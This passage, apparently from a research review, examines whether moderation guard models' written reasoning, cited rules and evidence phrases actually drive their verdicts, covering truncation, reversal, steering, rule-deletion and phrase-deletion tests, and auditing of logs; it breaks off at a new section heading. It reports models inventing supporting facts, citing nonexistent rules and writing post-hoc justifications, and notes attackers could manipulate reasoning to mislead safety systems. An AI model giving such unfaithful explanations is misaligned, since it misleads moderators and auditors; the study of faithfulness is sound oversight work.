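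Na gives a stricter bound, that at least 94.92% of the first-glance errors remain after reasoning, which would be 171 of the 180. This doesn't follow from the measurement, because the 5.08% is the rate of change over all inputs, and the changes may be concentrated on the hard ones. Reasoning could have corrected 51 of the 180 errors (28%) and still fit the measured rate.

A more basic problem is that re-sampling compares one piece of reasoning with another and never measures the first-glance verdict. If the reasoning reliably corrected all 180 errors, the guard would reach the same corrected verdict each time. Re-sampling would then show no changes, and Na's calculation would imply that all 180 errors were still there. A stable verdict therefore doesn't show that the reasoning had no effect. The same objection applies to the 2.5% change rate in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*.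 GuardReasoner's second training stage also rewards stable verdicts, so a low rate may partly reflect that training.

The study also makes an argument from information theory, written as I(Y; R | X) = 0, where Y is the correct label, R the guard's reasoning and X the content. The guard generates R from X, so R adds no information about Y beyond what X already provides. This is true, but it concerns the correct label, not the guard's own verdict. If a guard tossed a coin to decide whether to argue for "safe" or "unsafe" and then followed its own argument, its reasoning would completely determine its verdict while carrying no information about the correct label.

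Reasoning can also make an answer easier to compute without adding information. The steps for working out 17 × 24 contain nothing that the question doesn't already imply, but most people need them to get the answer. Na accepts this point and relies on the measurements instead.

The other measurement uses a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states to find out what information they contain. Na trained one on the guard's states when it gave its verdict and applied it to states from earlier in the reasoning. The probe's confidence that the content was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the end. Na concludes that the guard decides on its verdict before it writes the reasoning.

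The 0.67 figure seems to be an average over many inputs, so it could stay flat while individual inputs move in both directions. The probe may also detect a post's topic more than the guard's decision. For example, it could score a post quoting a news report about a poisoned dog as harmful at the start, before the reasoning establishes that the post's author is condemning the act. A stronger test would measure whether the probe's early reading predicts the final verdict on borderline posts. Even then, the probe would show only that the information is present, and the guard may not use it.

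### Changing the reasoning and watching the verdict

A more direct test is to change the reasoning and see whether the verdict changes. Researchers developed such tests for general language models. Turpin and colleagues (2023) had documented models that defended biased answers with convincing but misleading reasoning. Lanham and colleagues (2023) then altered the reasoning of Claude models by cutting it short and adding mistakes. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Lanham's team found that the link between the reasoning and the answer varied substantially from task to task.

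Suppose the forum's guard writes this before it returns "unsafe":

> The author is angry about a dog that howls at night. They say that if it howls one more night, they will put something in its bowl. An ordinary reader would take this to mean poison. Poisoning a dog is an injury to an animal.

Researchers could intervene in three ways:

- Cutting the reasoning short. The researcher deletes the last sentence, then the last two, and so on until nothing is left, and each time makes the guard give its verdict immediately. With no reasoning left, this gives the first-glance verdict that re-sampling misses. If the verdict is "unsafe" at every length, the guard didn't need the text. If it changes from "safe" to "unsafe" once the sentence about poison is in place, that sentence probably did the work.
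- Inserting an error. The researcher changes "poison" to "a bone". If the verdict stays "unsafe", the sentence may have had no influence, but the guard may also have corrected the mistake in a later sentence, which is what good reasoning should do. For this reason, *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts one step and deletes everything after it.
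- Substituting the opposite argument. The researcher replaces the whole passage with a case for "safe", for instance that the author is exaggerating. In *Breaking the Chain* (2026), the researchers put the altered reasoning at the start of the model's own reply, directly before the words "Final Verdict:", so that the model has only the verdict left to write. The original input stays the same.

Counting changed verdicts misses smaller effects. *LIFT* (2025) instead measures how much the probability of the original answer falls when a researcher replaces one step:

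log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r′)

Here a is the answer, q is the question, r is the original reasoning and r′ is the altered version. If the sentence about the bone lowers the probability of "unsafe" from 0.95 to 0.60, the verdict doesn't change. But the score is 0.46 (using natural logarithms), so the sentence had some influence.

*RFEval* (2026) counts a model's reasoning as faithful only if it passes two checks. The reasoning and the answer must support the same position both before and after contrary reasoning is inserted, and the insertion must change the position that at least one of them supports. A guard whose reasoning always matches its verdict, like Guard B in the swear-word scenario, would pass the first check but could fail the second.

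These tests can mislead when the reasoning includes its conclusion. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) studied open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and found that they tend to follow a closing line such as "The answer is X" instead of working out the answer again from the steps. Guards often end their reasoning with a similar sentence, such as "The post is therefore harmful". If a researcher corrupts the earlier steps but leaves that sentence in place, the guard may copy it, which makes the steps look irrelevant. If the researcher changes only that sentence, the verdict may flip although the argument is intact. The study recommends testing the model on the question alone, checking how the reasoning states its answer, and corrupting every position in turn.

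### What these tests find in general language models

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports the most detailed recent results. It tested five small instruction-tuned models (ordinary chatbot models without special training in reasoning) on four sets of yes-or-no questions. One set asks whether an action is socially appropriate, which is close to content moderation.

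For each model and task, the researchers took 50 correct answers and altered the reasoning behind them. In one test, they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In the other, GPT-5 made small edits so that the reasoning implied the opposite answer without stating it, which avoids the copying problem. The researchers also trained a probe to predict the final answer from the model's internal states just before it began to reason. The probe's score is an AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ranges cover the five models.

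| Task | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, reasoning reversed | Probe score before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the action appropriate? | 0–2% | 10–38% | 0.99–1.00 |
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 2–14% | 52–78% | 0.99–1.00 |
| Is the statement about sport plausible? | 10–52% | 16–54% | 0.81–0.96 |
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | 0–20% | 18–40% | 0.69–0.88 |

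When judging appropriateness, the models almost never needed their reasoning, and the probe could predict their answers nearly perfectly before they had written a word. This is the pattern expected of post-hoc reasoning, and it was clearest on this task, which is the closest to content moderation. Yet reversed reasoning still changed 10% to 38% of the answers.

Removing a model's reasoning tests whether the model needs it, whereas reversing the reasoning tests whether contrary reasoning can override the answer the model would otherwise give. On the anachronism task, removal changed at most 14% of answers, but reversal changed at least 52%. Given GuardReasoner's training objective, we would expect this pattern in a guard that decides early and then takes its verdict from the text. A researcher who ran only the reversal test might conclude that such a guard's reasoning produces its verdicts.

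The individual percentages are rough because each cell has only 50 answers. Five changed answers, for example, are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 21%. The sample also excludes wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how often reasoning leads a model to a wrong answer.

Cox and colleagues then pushed the models' internal states in the direction that the probe had associated with "yes" or "no" while the models were writing. This flipped answers much more often than an equally strong push in an unrelated direction. Some models invented facts to support the new answer, and one claimed that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the model stated true premises and then gave a conclusion that didn't follow from them. The push continued while the model wrote its answer, so some of its effect on the answer may not have come through the reasoning.

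Post-hoc reasoning seems weaker in reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to think at length before they answer. Cox and colleagues repeated the probe and steering experiments on one of these, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The probe was considerably less accurate on every task except anachronisms, and steering had almost no more effect than steering in an unrelated direction. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models mostly work out the answer while they reason, although they tested only one.

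Some guards are built from instruction-tuned models and others from reasoning models. GuardReasoner and ARBITER are Llama models that learned to imitate written reasoning, so the results on instruction-tuned models probably apply better to them. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard from GPT-OSS, a reasoning model, so its reasoning may influence its verdicts more. Both are guesses, because the extra training that turns a model into a guard could change how it uses its reasoning.

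The effect of changing a model's written reasoning also depends on how hard the case is. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) altered the reasoning of models handling safety-related requests and tracked an internal signal for unsafe content. In easy cases the signal jumped but quickly returned to its earlier course, while in hard cases the change lasted for many steps. The study did not check whether the final answer changed.

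*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the causal role of reasoning to task difficulty. Its most notable manipulation, confidence injection, had an error propagation rate of 36.8%. According to the paper, attackers could use such manipulations against safety systems that depend on written reasoning.

Even when the reasoning reaches a decision, the model may not carry it out. *BEAVER* (2025) sampled reasoning from two reasoning models and calculated how likely each was to then give an unsafe answer. On prompts that could elicit toxic text, the answer was still risky after 5.8% of one model's decisions to refuse and 3.0% of the other's. On programming tasks, the answer was risky in 22% and 49% of cases where the reasoning had drafted secure code. The toxicity tasks are closer to a guard model's work because both end in a simple decision, whereas writing code gives the model many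 more chances to depart from its plan.

If these patterns hold for guards, a single average will hide them. A guard might decide immediately on an explicit death threat and justify the verdict afterwards, but depend on its reasoning for a borderline case like the dog post. Na's 5.08% could consist largely of borderline cases. An operator should therefore check how a guard behaves on borderline posts, where the reasoning is most likely to affect the verdict and where moderators and users are most likely to read it.

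### The nearest test on a guard

No published study appears to cut short, corrupt or reverse a guard model's written reasoning and then check whether the verdict changes. In re-sampling, the guard writes the new reasoning itself, so it is never tested on an argument it would not have written. Wang and colleagues intervened on attention heads to build ConsisGuard, but their consistency score only compares the finished reasoning with the verdict.

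In the experiment closest to answering this question, Islam and colleagues replaced LR-GUARD's hidden states at every layer with those from another input. This changed the model's confidence in the right answer.

However, they measured the average change in the probability of the correct label, which doesn't show how often the verdict changed. They also replaced the states for the harmless case, the harmful case and the comparison all at once, so the experiment can't show whether the guard's verdict comes from comparing the two cases or was already stored in the states for one of them.

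The missing experiment would not be difficult to run, because Liu and colleagues have released GuardReasoner's models, code and training data. A researcher could remove and reverse the model's reasoning on a few hundred posts, delete any sentence that states the conclusion, and report the results for clear and borderline posts separately.

### Explanations written after the verdict

An explanation that the guard writes after the verdict can still be accurate, but cutting or reversing it would not show whether it is. Reasoning that does produce the verdict can also be unfaithful. Suppose the word "damn" makes the guard write that the dog post is a threat, and the guard then bases its verdict on that sentence. Cutting or reversing the reasoning would change the verdict, so the reasoning would pass both tests. But the explanation never mentions "damn", even though deleting the word from the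 post would change both the reasoning and the verdict. Checking faithfulness therefore requires editing the post as well as the reasoning.

How much to trust an explanation written after the verdict depends partly on what the model can use to write it. ThinkGuard and YuFeng-XGuard continue from their own verdict, so the internal states they computed for the post are still available. Those states may contain whatever drove the decision, but the model could also write a plausible justification from the post and the verdict alone.

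LR-GUARD's explanations are somewhat more closely connected to its verdicts. During training, errors in the reconstructed text also adjust the hidden states behind the verdict, which encourages the guard to keep the information needed for the explanation and the verdict in the same place. In a check on 100 examples, one annotator judged whether the reconstructed text kept the meaning of ARBITER's reasoning and whether it agreed with LR-GUARD's verdict, but neither judgment tests faithfulness.

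The weakest arrangement is one Na proposes to save time, in which a small classifier gives the verdict and another component writes a justification only on request. If that component receives only the post and the verdict, it has no information about how the classifier decided. It can generate a good argument for removing the dog post, but the argument will match the classifier's actual basis only if both happened to respond to the same words.

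An operator could test a verdict-first guard by making it begin its reply to the dog post with the wrong verdict, "safe", and letting it continue. If it then argues just as fluently that the post is tired exaggeration, its explanation depends heavily on the verdict. The models that Cox and colleagues pushed towards wrong answers often did something similar when they invented supporting facts. If the guard did this too, a convincing explanation would be poor evidence that the verdict is right, since the guard can produce one for either side. Its normal explanations could still be true, because on most posts the verdict and its usual reasons go together.

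## Do the rules and phrases an explanation cites support the decision?

A guard's explanation often cites a rule from the policy and quotes phrases from the content as evidence. For the dog post, it cites the rule on threats and quotes the words "putting something in its bowl". These are easier to test than a whole passage of reasoning, because anyone with the policy and the post can check them against both, and a researcher can delete the rule or the phrase and run the guard again.

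### Five kinds of citation failure

Suppose the forum's owner adds a second rule: "Harassment. Remove a post that insults another member." A guard that flags the dog post can now get its citation wrong in at least five ways.

| Failure | What the guard writes | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that does not exist | "This breaks rule 7 on cruelty to animals." | The forum has two rules, and neither is about cruelty in general. |
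| Real rule, misquoted | "The rule on threats bans 'any mention of injuring an animal'." | The rule requires a stated intention to injure. |
| Real rule that does not apply | "The rule on threats applies." | The owner reads the post as exaggeration, which the rule's second sentence protects. |
| Words not in the content | "The author plans to put 'poison in its bowl'." | The author wrote "something". |
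| Right verdict, wrong category | "Unsafe. Category: Harassment." | The owner wants the post removed, but as a threat. It insults nobody. |

The misquoted rule and the invented word are especially harmful on a borderline post, because each hides the doubt that a moderator is supposed to resolve. If the post had said "poison", a moderator wouldn't have to work out what "something" meant.

Lawyers have a similar problem with AI-written briefs. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false legal citations, took its types of error from court cases. These errors include citing cases that do not exist, giving wrong page numbers, quoting text that does not appear in the cited case, and citing real cases that do not support the claim.

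### How often models get citations wrong

No published study appears to report how often guard models cite rules that don't exist or don't apply. The closest measurements are of general language models answering legal questions or moderating posts.

*NitiBench+* (2026) asked 33 models questions about Thai law and checked each section they cited against a collection of statutes. When the models had to cite from memory, the best almost never invented a section. Gemini 4 Carbon cited 3 non-existent sections out of 3,995. Across all the models, the researchers found 19,815 invented citations. In 82% of these, the law was not in the statute book, and in the rest, the law was real but had no such section. This check covers only the first row of the table above, since a section can exist and still be irrelevant to the question.

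Models are much worse at citing laws that presumably appear less often in their training data. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, put 120 questions to three freely accessible models. When asked directly for an article of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the models were right 94% to 100% of the time. For the Saudi data protection law, they fabricated 60% to 77% of their citations, whether the question was in English or Arabic. They stated a confidence above 0.8 for 91% of the fabricated citations, so a reader could not have relied on the confidence score to spot them.

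A guard with a built-in policy also cites from memory, and a small forum's rules would be even less familiar to it than the Saudi law. A guard that receives the policy in the request, as gpt-oss-safeguard does, can copy the rule from there, so it should invent fewer rules. Neither legal study tested this with a moderation policy.

Written rules don't help much if they are vague. *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media* (2024) tested language models as moderators for independently run servers, each with its own rules. If a server's only rule was something like "be good", the models could fall back on generally accepted norms that the community had never adopted. The study gives examples of this but doesn't report how often it happened.

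*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to ordinary moderation. The researchers divided a policy for the social network Bluesky into 177 rules, gave it to general models and asked for a verdict on each post. In a second turn, they asked for a short explanation and exact quotations from the policy. On 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated, the open model Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% of the rules and Qwen 3.5 never cited 47.5%. Some uncited rules are to be expected, because the policy also covers matters such as copyright and spam, while the sample came from nine categories of harmful posts.

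When the two models gave a post the same label, they cited much the same rules. The rank correlation between their citation counts, where 1 means an identical ranking, was 0.82, but it fell to 0.58 when they disagreed on the label. Qwen tended to cite an exception when it judged a post safe, and Gemma tended to cite the definition of "rude" when it flagged the same post. Either the models reached different verdicts because they read the policy differently, or each chose quotations to suit a verdict it had already given. The study can't distinguish these two explanations because the models were asked for quotations after they gave their verdicts.

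### Three checks on a cited rule

The weakest check uses software to look up the cited rule's number and search the policy for the quoted words. This needs no judgement and catches the invented rule and the misquotation in the table. The check misses a guard that quotes the first sentence of the threats rule exactly but leaves out the exception for exaggeration.

An output format can also prevent some failures. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a guard that writes one analysis and then lists the identifiers of the violated rules. A valid list contains only identifiers from the supplied policy, so it cannot include the forum's imaginary rule 7, but it can still include Harassment for the dog post. The analysis also need not explain each rule separately, so a moderator who sees three identifiers may not learn which words broke which rule.

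A stronger check is to have a judge model or a person decide whether the rule applies, as in ConsisGuard's grounding score. How much this catches depends on how strict the judge's standard is. *EADC* (2026), a test of legal compliance with 190 cases, compares the law that a model cites with a reference answer, and accepts the citation if it refers to the same law or regulation. Applied to the forum, this standard would accept a citation of "the forum's rules" that didn't name a specific rule. EADC's score also leaves out cases in which the model failed to notice any problem.

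People don't agree reliably on which rule supports a decision. In the Bluesky study, two of the researchers independently compared Gemma's and Qwen's policy quotations on posts where the models had disagreed. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They had no expert moderators to ask. On posts that one model labeled "rude" and the other "safe", the two researchers agreed on which model had the better policy support in 60% of cases and on which made the better decision in 40%. One person's rating of a borderline citation is therefore weak evidence, and so is a judge model's, even if it gives the same rating every time.

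A citation may have had no influence on the verdict, even if everyone accepts it. The strongest check is to delete the cited rule from the policy and run the guard again. If the forum deletes its rule on threats, the rest of the policy doesn't forbid the dog post, so a guard that applies the policy should change its verdict to "safe".

*LPG* (2026), which introduces a guard of the same name, ran this test on three other models. A later audit, *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), ran it on LPG, using 182 cases that LPG had flagged as unsafe. The audit also replaced the violated rule with its permissive opposite, which for the forum would be "Allow a post that states an intention to injure an animal".

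| Model | Change to the policy | Verdicts that became "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Violated rule deleted | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B with written reasoning | Violated rule deleted | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B | Violated rule deleted | 36% |
| LPG | Violated rule deleted | 44.5% |
| LPG | Violated rule replaced by its opposite | 7.1% |

All of these figures should be close to 100%. The specialised guard DynaGuard did worse than the general model Qwen3-4B. Writing out its reasoning made Qwen3-4B follow the policy more closely. The LPG figures come from a different study, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

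The audit also found that LPG cited the correct position of the violated rule in 91% to 95% of cases, even after the researchers shuffled the list of rules or added irrelevant ones. But reversing that rule's meaning changed only 7.1% of the verdicts, about the same as the 7.5% that changed when they only shuffled the list. Deleting the rule had a much larger effect. LPG seems to respond more to whether the list has a rule on the topic than to what the rule requires. On the forum, a guard like this could remove the dog post and cite a rule that allows it, and the citation would pass the matching check.

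Changing a limit in a rule tests for the opposite error, a "safe" verdict that should become "unsafe". *Jev-Guard* (2026), a paper on a guard for AI agents' actions, reports one example. A request set the retention period for some analytics data to 90 days, which the policy allowed. When the researchers cut the limit to 30 days, the guard still answered that the request complied. One case can't give an error rate, but an operator can easily repeat the test with any rule that contains a number.

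### What an unchanged verdict means

If a moderation model still labels a post "unsafe" after the cited rule is removed from its list, another rule on the list may cover the post. The model may also have learned its own rule in training, such as one against threats, or it may be reacting to features such as an angry tone rather than applying any rule.

Deleting the whole policy helps to show why a guard still flags content after the violated rule is removed. If the verdict becomes "safe" only when every rule is gone, the guard needs some policy in the request but not necessarily the rule it cited. If the verdict stays "unsafe" with no policy at all, the guard is using something it learned in training. The three models in the *LPG* study had F1 scores between 26.9% and 56.6% with the full policy. Without it, they mostly defaulted to "safe" and scored below 6%. A rule learned in training is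 therefore probably not the only reason DynaGuard kept flagging content after the violated rule was removed. It more likely flagged suspicious-looking content whenever it had some list of rules to enforce.

Other guard models rely more on their training. Majumdar and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 0.14 on 1,000 random Bluesky posts when it used its built-in policy, and 0.24 when the request included Bluesky's policy. The general model it was built from scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy. On 1,000 posts from verified organisations, none of which the human annotators considered unsafe, Llama Guard 4 flagged 15.3% under its own policy and 4.5% under Bluesky's. The supplied policy changed its behaviour but didn't fully replace what it had learned in training.

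If deleting the written rule doesn't change the verdict, the rule wasn't necessary for that verdict, but the guard may still have used it. The guard may apply the forum's rule on threats to the dog post when that rule is present, and fall back on a learned rule when it is missing. An explanation that cites the written rule could then be faithful despite the result of the deletion test.

Replacing the rule with its opposite avoids part of this problem. If the operator's policy is supposed to take priority, a guard that reads the reversed rule has to change its verdict, whatever it learned in training. Another option is to add a rule that no guard could have learned, such as "Remove a post that mentions a time of day", and test it on a harmless post about bin collection at 7 a.m. If the guard flags the post and cites the new rule, the rule must have influenced the verdict. These two tests show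 the owner more directly than deletion does whether editing the policy will change what the guard does.

### Removing the evidence phrases, and keeping only them

The same checks work for evidence phrases. Software can search the post for the quoted words, which catches phrases that aren't there, such as "poison in its bowl". People can judge whether the phrases are what breaks the rule. Researchers can then edit the content to test whether the verdict depended on the phrases.

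The standard measures for this last step come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the words that support each label. Let x be the post, e the evidence phrases, and p the probability that the guard gives to "unsafe":

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without e)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(e alone)

Suppose the guard gives the dog post a probability of 0.92 and cites "putting something in its bowl". Deleting those five words lowers the probability to 0.15, so comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.15 = 0.77. Keeping only those words gives a probability of 0.88, so sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04. Faithful phrases should have high comprehensiveness, because the verdict depends on them, and low sufficiency, because they are nearly enough on their own. Confusingly, a lower sufficiency score means that the phrases are more sufficient.

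The two measures are useful together because each can mislead alone. In the table below, the guard always starts from 0.92.

| Phrases removed | Only phrases kept | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.04 | The verdict needs the phrases, and they are almost enough alone. |
| 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.62 | The verdict needs the phrases and their context. |
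| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.04 | The phrases are enough, but so is the rest of the post. |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.72 | The verdict depends on something else, such as the swear word. |

For the dog post, the first row should worry the owner, even though it looks best. On their own, the words "putting something in its bowl" describe feeding a dog. A guard that gives them 0.88 would probably flag a member who posts about a new brand of biscuits. Its evidence phrase is faithful, but the test shows that the guard has a poor reason for its verdict. The second row is closer to how a person reads the post, since the threat comes from the bowl and the howling together.

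Deletion also produces text that no one would write, and a guard may behave oddly on it. A useful control is to delete five other words at random. If that lowers the probability to 0.20, the drop to 0.15 from deleting the cited phrase is weak evidence that the guard relied on that phrase. DeYoung and colleagues call measuring faithfulness a topic "ripe for additional research".

### LEG's highlighted words

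*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LEG, a small guard model that explains its verdicts only by highlighting words in the user's prompt. It has between 22 and 304 million parameters and doesn't generate text. One component classifies the prompt as safe or unsafe, and another labels each word in it. Both use the same internal representation of the prompt, but the word labels don't feed into the verdict.

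LEG needed training examples with the unsafe words marked, but existing datasets had only verdicts. Islam and Surdeanu asked GPT-4o-mini about each prompt twice, once why people considered it safe and once why they considered it unsafe, so one question always had a false premise. If the model gave the correct verdict both times, they kept the words that appeared in both answers. Otherwise they discarded the labels. For a request to hack into an account and steal personal data, one answer listed "hack into" and "steal personal data", and the other listed "hack", "steal personal data" and "account", so the final labels were "hack" and "steal personal data". The method produced labels for 66% to 86% of the prompts, depending on the dataset.

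This is a sensible way to stop a model from justifying whatever label it receives, which is the weakness of most training data for reasoning guards, but it doesn't show that the labels match human judgement. To check that, one expert marked the unsafe words in 50 prompts from each of three test sets, and the expert's agreement with GPT-4o-mini had a kappa of 0.44 to 0.55. According to the paper, most of the disagreement was about where a phrase ends, such as when GPT-4o-mini marked "kill" and the expert marked "kill someone". That difference would matter for the dog post, because a moderator would learn very little from "bowl" alone.

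Islam and Surdeanu scored LEG's highlights against the GPT-4o-mini labels by F1. If the labels mark "putting something in its bowl" and a guard highlights only the last four words, its precision is 100%, its recall is 80% and its F1 is 89%. When trained and tested on the same dataset, the largest LEG scored 79.6% on AEGIS2.0, 75.8% on WildGuardMix and 66.0% on ToxicChat, three datasets of prompts to chatbots.

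They also compared LEG with LIME and SHAP, two general methods that estimate each word's influence on a model by running it on many altered copies of the text. These scored far lower than LEG, at most 46% on the same comparison. The researchers conclude that such methods are less effective. But LIME and SHAP try to find the words that influenced the model being explained, while the labels mark the words that GPT-4o-mini found unsafe. If the model was reacting to the wrong words, a method that reported them accurately would score badly.

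To test faithfulness, the paper masks the words that LEG labelled unsafe with the most confidence and measures the F1 of LEG's verdicts. On AEGIS2.0, the largest model's F1 fell from 87.8% to 66.1% with one word masked and to 37.8% with three. On WildGuardMix, it fell only from 88.0% to 77.7% with three. The highlighted words clearly matter to many of the verdicts, but the paper does not compare these results with masking other words or test whether the highlighted words would be enough on their own.

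### ARBITER argues both sides

ARBITER, the guard by Islam, Alam and Surdeanu that argues for a harmless and a harmful reading before comparing them, adds evidence phrases to its written reasoning. After the comparison, it names the winning side and outputs a verdict with a list of phrases. For the dog post, the result might look like this (an invented example):

A moderation model compares a safe and an unsafe reading of a text. In the safe reading, the author is short of sleep and exaggerating, and names no poison. In the unsafe reading, the author threatens to put something harmful in a neighbour's dog's food. The model's deliberation concludes that the unsafe reading has better support, since the threat has a condition and a method. The model labels the text unsafe and gives the phrase "putting something in its bowl" as its explanation.

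In the training examples, Islam and colleagues shuffled the order of the two cases before the comparison so that the model wouldn't learn to favour whichever came first. They limited each case to 24 tokens, a sentence or two at most, and the comparison to 40.

ARBITER's instructions require the phrases to be exact words from the prompt. For a safe verdict, the explanation is always "safe prompt", so a moderator looking for threats the guard missed gets no phrases, although the two hypotheses may help. ARBITER also has no operator's policy to cite. Its instructions define an unsafe prompt in one sentence, as one that requests or encourages harmful, illegal, abusive or dangerous actions. It can therefore quote the words about the bowl but can't cite the forum's rule.

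**Phrase accuracy.** ARBITER learned to pick out phrases from LEG's labels, and Islam and colleagues scored it on the same labels. When tested on the dataset it was trained on, ARBITER had an F1 of 76.4% on AEGIS2.0, 78.1% on WildGuardMix and 66.7% on ToxicChat, which is similar to LEG. It did better than LEG when the test dataset was different from the training dataset. For example, after training on ToxicChat, ARBITER scored 62.7% on WildGuardMix, while the largest LEG model scored 38.1%.

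ARBITER's reasoning contributed less to its scores than its design suggests. A version of its base model trained to give only the verdict and the phrases scored within about 2 points of the full system on familiar data and up to 5 points lower on unfamiliar data. All these scores measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini, which itself agreed moderately with the human expert.

Two annotators read ARBITER's reasoning on 200 prompts from AEGIS2.0, half safe and half unsafe. They judged that in about 85% of cases, both hypotheses argued for their own side and the comparison chose one of them. The comparison agreed with the final verdict in about 85% of cases and with the correct label in about 80%. The annotators rarely disagreed, with kappas from 0.83 to 0.92.

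Islam and colleagues describe this as strong internal consistency, though in about 30 of the 200 cases the comparison did not support the verdict. That seems to be a higher rate of contradiction than any model had in Jin and Chen's code-review study. The declared winner matched the verdict in 99.5% of cases, so the mismatch is between the comparison and the line that names the winner. The researchers may have caused this by adding the correct winners to the training examples. The token limit may also have cut off some comparisons before they reached a decision.

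ARBITER's verdicts also seem to be more accurate than its comparisons. Its error rates on the full AEGIS2.0 test set imply that about 86% of its verdicts would be right on an equal mix of safe and unsafe prompts, while about 80% of the comparisons in the sample were right. If the verdicts depended only on the comparisons, they couldn't be more accurate except by luck, so they probably also depend directly on the prompt.

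The annotators did not rate ARBITER's evidence phrases, but Islam and colleagues tested them by deletion. They took unsafe prompts that ARBITER had correctly flagged, deleted the first phrase, the first two, the first three, or all of them, and ran ARBITER again each time. Before any deletion, the average probability of "unsafe" was 0.99. They report the drop in this probability, called comprehensiveness, for each step and its average over the four steps, which they call the area over the perturbation curve. That average was between 0.30 and 0.70 across nine combinations of training and test data.

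The table compares these results with LEG's, for guards that trained and tested on the same dataset. LEG is the largest version.

| | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARBITER, phrase F1 | 76.4% | 78.1% | 66.7% |
| ARBITER, "unsafe" probability after deleting all phrases | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| LEG, word F1 | 79.6% | 75.8% | 66.0% |
| LEG, verdict F1 before and after masking three words | 87.8% → 37.8% | 88.0% → 77.7% | 79.8% → 56.8% |

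ARBITER's phrases matched the labels best on WildGuardMix, but deleting them also had the least effect there. An average of 0.56 could mean that ARBITER became unsure about most prompts, or that it stayed almost certain about half of them, in which case half of the verdicts would not have needed the cited phrases. LEG has the same weakness on this dataset. WildGuardMix includes many adversarial prompts, which may repeat or disguise a harmful request, so the remaining text may still be enough to justify the verdict. Whatever the cause, a model can cite the phrases an annotator would choose without citing the ones that decided its verdict.

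The positive results on AEGIS2.0 are evidence that ARBITER's phrases matter to its verdicts, and few other guards have such evidence. But the test leaves out the random-word control and doesn't include a run with only the phrases, so it measures comprehensiveness but not sufficiency. A guard that flags any prompt containing "kill" and cites that word would also pass. Islam and colleagues also don't report how many of ARBITER's phrases they couldn't find in the prompts, which would have shown how often at least one guard cites words that aren't there.

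The test also covers only correct verdicts, but readers most need to know what the guard reacted to when it wrongly flags a prompt. The version of ARBITER trained on WildGuardMix flagged 38% of the safe prompts in AEGIS2.0, and the test included none of the phrases the model cited for those verdicts.

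## Can auditors use a guard's explanations to find its mistakes?

Deleting a phrase or reversing a rule requires access to the guard. Auditors often have only a log of its decisions, and they read a sample of it weeks or months later. They may work for the forum's owner or for an outside firm doing a legally required audit. Either way, they look for wrong verdicts, such as the removal of a post about dog biscuits, and for unclear rules that careful readers interpret differently. They also look for patterns that no single case would show, such as a guard that removes swearing far more often than the policy calls for.

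### gpt-oss-safeguard gives two explanations

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is the best-known guard designed to let people read its reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the developer supplies a policy and some content, and the model returns a conclusion along with its reasoning. The developer can then revise the policy and run the model again without retraining it.

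OpenAI had proposed a similar loop for an earlier model in *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023). Policy experts label a small set of examples, and GPT-4 labels the same set without seeing their answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasons, look for ambiguity in the policy and clarify it. They repeat this until they are satisfied. OpenAI claimed that the loop cut the time for a policy change from months to hours.

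The technology news site Techdirt pointed out in *OpenAI Says GPT-4 Is Great For Content Moderation* that GPT-4 might not answer accurately when a reviewer asks why it classified something in a certain way. That objection applies to any reason a model gives after its verdict. gpt-oss-safeguard partly avoids the problem because it reasons before giving its verdict.

However, it can also write a second explanation afterwards. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, the model works through the policy in a reasoning channel and gives its decision in an output channel, in a format the developer chooses. The simplest format is a single 0 or 1. Another adds the category or rule that the content violates. The fullest adds a list of rule identifiers, a confidence level and a rationale of one or two sentences or a few bullet points. OpenAI advises developers to have the model decide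 first and then justify the decision, so this rationale is a post-hoc explanation of the verdict. OpenAI also claims that the model reasons more carefully when it has to give a rationale, but provides no figures.

An auditor therefore needs to know which text the log contains. The guide describes a connection to Osprey, a rules engine that logs the category and "the model's rationale". If an operator stores only the output channel, the auditor gets the short justification and not the reasoning that came before the verdict. The auditor would want to see both because they could differ. For the dog post, three sentences of the reasoning might be about the swearing while the rationale mentions only the bowl.

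Long policies also make mistakes harder to find. OpenAI's early testing suggests that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best, although the model can give reasonable output with about 10,000. Majumdar and colleagues counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy and 26,298 in Meta's. OpenAI suggests compressing long policies, so the guard may apply a summary that leaves out an exception in the published rules. Its explanations could then follow the summary perfectly and still lead to wrong verdicts. To find these mistakes, the auditor has to compare the summary with the full policy.

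### OpenAI's warning about the reasoning

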